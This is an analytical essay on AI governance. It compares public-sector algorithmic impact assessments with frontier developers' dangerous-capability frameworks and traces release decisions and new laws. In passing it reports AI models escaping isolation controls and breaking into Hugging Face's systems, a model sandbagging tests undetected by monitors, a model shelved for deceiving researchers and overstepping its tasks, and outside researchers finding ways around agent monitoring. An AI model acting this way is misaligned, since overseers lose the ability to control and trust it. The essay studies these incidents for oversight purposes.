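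In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab studied 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Most were stopped for more than one reason. Common reasons included doubts about whether the system worked, protests, press investigations and lawsuits. Impact assessments were not among the main reasons.

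Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, analysed 40 cases from public and private organisations. They describe a process with six phases, which can repeat: someone discovers a harm, diagnoses its cause and spreads the word, the critics and the organisation argue about it, the organisation decides, and the algorithm is shut down. An impact assessment could in principle identify a harm and its cause, but the process they describe is a campaign, and campaigns mostly begin after people have been harmed.

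Neither study shows that assessments are useless. When a city cancels software because "it did not work", the evidence may have come from an assessment that no newspaper mentions. Amsterdam's Smart Check would have looked like such a case if journalists had not obtained the test results. Both studies also cover only cancellations that became public, which probably overstates the influence of the press and campaigners.

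An assessment is most likely to stop a project before launch, when nobody has been harmed and the press has not covered it, and there could be many such cases. Dutch central government organisations alone told the Court of Audit that 141 of their AI systems had ended within five years, more than twice as many as the Data Justice Lab found across all the countries it studied. Most of the 141 probably ended for ordinary reasons, such as the end of an experiment. If a DPIA stopped even five of them, neither group of researchers is likely to have heard about it.

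## What the record implies for assessing dangerous capabilities

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, also run dangerous-capability assessments before release. They test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and use the result to decide how to release or protect it. The developer judges the danger of a product it wants to sell, much as a city rates the risk of software it wants to use. But in 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publicly delayed, restricted or shelved models after testing them, so there are some decisions to examine.

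### From threshold to release

Under a frontier AI safety policy, the developer first sets a threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do to count as dangerous. It then tests the model and judges whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, restricts the release or delays it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that have published such policies.

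OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does all the laboratory work without human help |
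| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or speeds it up about fivefold for several months |
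| What OpenAI must do | Add safeguards before release | Add safeguards during development too |

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would be a warning sign. If it needs more evidence, it can turn to experts, outside testers or laboratory studies. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's top management makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

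Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way. In April 2026 the laboratory added lower levels that trigger an assessment earlier, and raised its security standard to cover insider threats and well-resourced criminal groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a stricter release rule, which allowed the company to release a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. The current version (2026) relies more on published plans, reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, and outside review of those reports.

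The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. METR (2025) turned that chapter into a sample framework in which a developer identifies risks and sorts them into tiers, with blanks for each company to fill in.

### How far the comparison goes

Self-assessment is a problem in both fields. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges a model's residual risk and, in unclear cases, decides whether the framework covers the model. Commercial pressure is another problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as striving to regain the initiative.

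Developers also choose which dangers to look for. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion risks, such as political manipulation, because they did not fit its definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear risks to a list for further research because nobody can study them fully without classified information. Both reasons are defensible, but slow-building harms now get less attention under the company's framework than sudden ones.

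In other ways the comparison is misleading:

- Few companies build frontier models, so a regulator could read every assessment. A European regulator that receives thousands of FRIA forms can't do that.
- Hacking is easier to measure than discrimination, since an attack either works or fails.
- A city can count the families it wrongly flagged, but nobody can wait to count catastrophes. If each release carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, 30 releases in a row would still pass without one about one time in five, so a clean record proves little.
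- Publishing everything could help attackers. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found two software flaws that nobody had known about.
- A model can perform worse in a test than in real use. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Tests for dangerous capabilities can cause damage, unlike a Dutch team's five-hour discussion of an algorithm. OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to see everything its models could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

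### Releases that tests appear to have changed

In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model, gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In an outside review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

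The restriction looks like a real but short-lived response to the test results. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The public change log of its policy lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but none for hacking. Anthropic therefore probably acted on its own judgement, and another company with the same results could have released the model to everyone. The restriction may also have been good publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive.

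OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra are better documented:

1. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)).
2. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). It restarted that run on 28 August.
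3. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)).
4. On 3 September it began to release Astra, starting with businesses. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking functions.

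The release came 27 days after the first warning, and in that time OpenAI narrowed the product and added safeguards. However, it is hard to separate the effect of the assessment from that of the Hugging Face break-in. The two-week training pause followed the break-in, so OpenAI would probably have ordered it whatever the threshold. One safeguard is easier to attribute to the assessment. After the 7 August finding, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, where before it had monitored only training and tests. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which suggests that OpenAI did not add it just for appearances.

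OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as people intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

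A capability threshold would not have stopped GPT-6.1, because OpenAI had already released a Critical model with safeguards. The commercial stakes are also unclear. Customers don't want software that opens their apps without permission, so OpenAI had an ordinary business reason to hold it back. Gangwar calls the decision a cancellation and Beaumont a delay. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers may have waited only about a month longer than planned. Still, OpenAI withdrew a product it had prepared for October because of a test, and most rights assessments can't be shown to have had that much effect.

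### Thresholds and promises that moved

Developers have also changed the rules they test against:

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear risks to a research list |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from a security standard that had excluded only some of them |
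| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrote its whole policy |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added earlier triggers and stricter security |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announced that it was rewriting its framework |

Some of these revisions are normal maintenance. Anthropic gave a reason for each of its changes, and a policy needs correction to stay useful. The timing of revisions matters more. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026, eleven days after it said it could not rule out that level.

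The most disputed change is Anthropic's. In its first policy, from 2023, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Since April 2026 the policy has instead stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

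The published documents don't show either company waiving a required safeguard for a particular model. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It would have to announce this, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Its announcements about Astra don't mention using this clause.

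### Someone else should set the trigger

Organisations that classify their own systems have a reason to choose a low category, and frontier developers also write the categories. A high test score doesn't settle whether a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold, because the Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic" judgement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic finds the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and can't tell how much assurance would be enough. An outside body could write the thresholds, or at least decide whether a model has crossed them.

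The obvious objection is that outsiders know less and move more slowly. Legislators also tend to pick something easy to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, which is a poor guide to whether the model can hack a browser. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's own thresholds do not depend on these legal limits.

That argument supports letting developers draft the thresholds, but it is a weak reason to let them loosen thresholds alone. One option is to require an outside body to approve any change that makes a rule less strict. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. That update did not give the Trust a veto over the thresholds.

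### An untested capability should count as a risk

Canada's questionnaire gives "we don't know" the lowest score. Scoring unknowns this way when assessing capabilities could hide a dangerous model. Suppose a developer divides a cyberattack into five stages and sets its threshold at a 10% chance that the model completes all of them. In tests, the model completes four of the stages 90%, 80%, 90% and 70% of the time, but the test for the fifth isn't ready by the launch date. If success at one stage doesn't depend on the others, the model's chance of completing all four tested stages is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 45%.

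| What the developer assumes about the fifth stage | Chance of a complete attack | Over the 10% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The model always fails (unknown scored as lowest) | 0% | No |
| The model succeeds 60% of the time (its true rate, which nobody has measured) | 27% | Yes |
| The model always succeeds (unknown scored as highest) | 45% | Yes |

Giving the untested fifth stage the lowest score makes the model look harmless, however good it is at the other four. It would fall below the 10% threshold only if it failed the fifth stage more than 78% of the time. The developer should finish that test before launch, or launch with added safeguards until the test is done. If the success rates for the four known stages had multiplied to 8%, the developer could have launched without the fifth test, because the total could not have reached 10%.

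A poor test creates the same problem less visibly. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several tries and keeping the best answer. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. But a model that solves a task on 7% of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 52% of the time. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

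OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted before they were certain. OpenAI tightened its security while it still could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but published a report on the risk of sabotage because it found this conclusion increasingly difficult to establish.

The rule needs a limit because nobody can test everything a model might do. If every gap counted as a danger, developers would never launch anything or would stop taking the label seriously. Caution can also harm legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by people defending their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rule is more workable if it covers only the stages in a written description of the attack, and if the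 extra safeguards end when somebody has run the missing test.

### The action should come before the result

A European city that finds a serious risk in its FRIA still has to debate what to do, while a US federal agency must stop using a system that lacks a required safeguard. On paper, OpenAI's 2025 framework also set a response in advance by requiring the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

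In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the work and continued the rest under new controls. That may have complied with the rule, since the company was specifying safeguards at the time. But because the rule left the content of the safeguards until later, OpenAI decided what a Critical model requires while it had one it wanted to release.

Developers can reply that a company which binds itself may lose ground to less careful rivals, leaving the world no safer. OpenAI's clause on rivals and the appendix on competitors in Anthropic's current policy both address this concern. A fixed response can also be wrong in a particular case, as the US Coast Guard's retirement of a rescue tool may have been.

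A rule that the developer must stop unless a named executive signs and publishes a reason to continue would meet most of this objection. OpenAI moved towards such a rule in September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run of the kind that preceded Astra. These are early guidelines, and OpenAI would still judge its own documents.

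### An outsider should see the evidence

The British regulator found the "high" rating in Snap's chatbot assessment only because it demanded the document. METR (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways to avoid the monitoring, as well as training runs that nobody monitored when they began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models, although the Hugging Face break-in gave it another strong reason to.

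In November OpenAI announced longer arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The organisations work in a secure environment at the company, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

Secrecy is easier to justify in assessments of dangerous capabilities than in most rights assessments. A full account of Astra's browser attack would have helped criminals until the software's maintainers fixed the flaws. That is a reason not to publish the account, but a vetted assessor could still read it. A regulator could get the details while the public got a summary, as happens with a FRIA.

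A harder problem is that the company invites the assessors. An organisation that writes a harsh report may worry that it won't be invited back, whatever the rules on disputes. Google's consultants at BSR were in a similar position when they assessed its celebrity recognition service. It would help if a regulator chose the assessors and developers paid for their work through a common fund.

### The assessment should reopen when the model or its use changes

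The Dutch FRAIA often remains a one-off exercise, and the AI Act leaves it to deployers to notice when their FRIAs are out of date. OpenAI's framework is clearer about when to reassess. A significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers train it further or download it, reopens the assessment. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has also committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

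On 1 September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet. Four weeks later it withheld the next Astra model, GPT-6.1, because of how it behaved. OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 if it had treated the model as a small update covered by the earlier assessment.

However, developers now change their models so often that constant reassessment could become routine paperwork. OpenAI's framework mostly exempts smaller models derived from one that was below the High threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in capability. This is sensible, but the developer has to suspect a jump before it looks for one. Running a quick automated test on every version, and a full assessment only when the score changes, would avoid most of the paperwork without relying on that suspicion.

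### What the new rules require

GovAI says company policies were a model for much of the new law, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for California and New York, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

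| Rule | When | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
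| White House accord (voluntary) | By 31 December 2026 | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |

Under all four rules, developers still appear to decide what triggers action. The state laws require companies to publish frameworks but let them set the thresholds. Publication makes it easier to notice when a company changes a threshold. OpenAI has urged governments to strengthen public bodies that can test models before release, which would go further than any of these rules.

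The rules are also weak on untested capabilities. A developer that has never tested for a danger has no result to disclose, and it reports an incident only after something has gone wrong. The rules give little detail on what a company must do when a model crosses a threshold. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

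The outside audits are the biggest improvement. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed under the White House accord to hire auditors. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors may begin without an agreed standard to apply. If they only check whether a company followed its own framework, the company can pass by loosening the framework first.

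An annual audit may also come too late to affect a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, withheld GPT-6.1 at the end of that month and released GPT-6.2 in November. An annual auditor would have seen all three decisions only after the company made them, unless the audit fell in those weeks.
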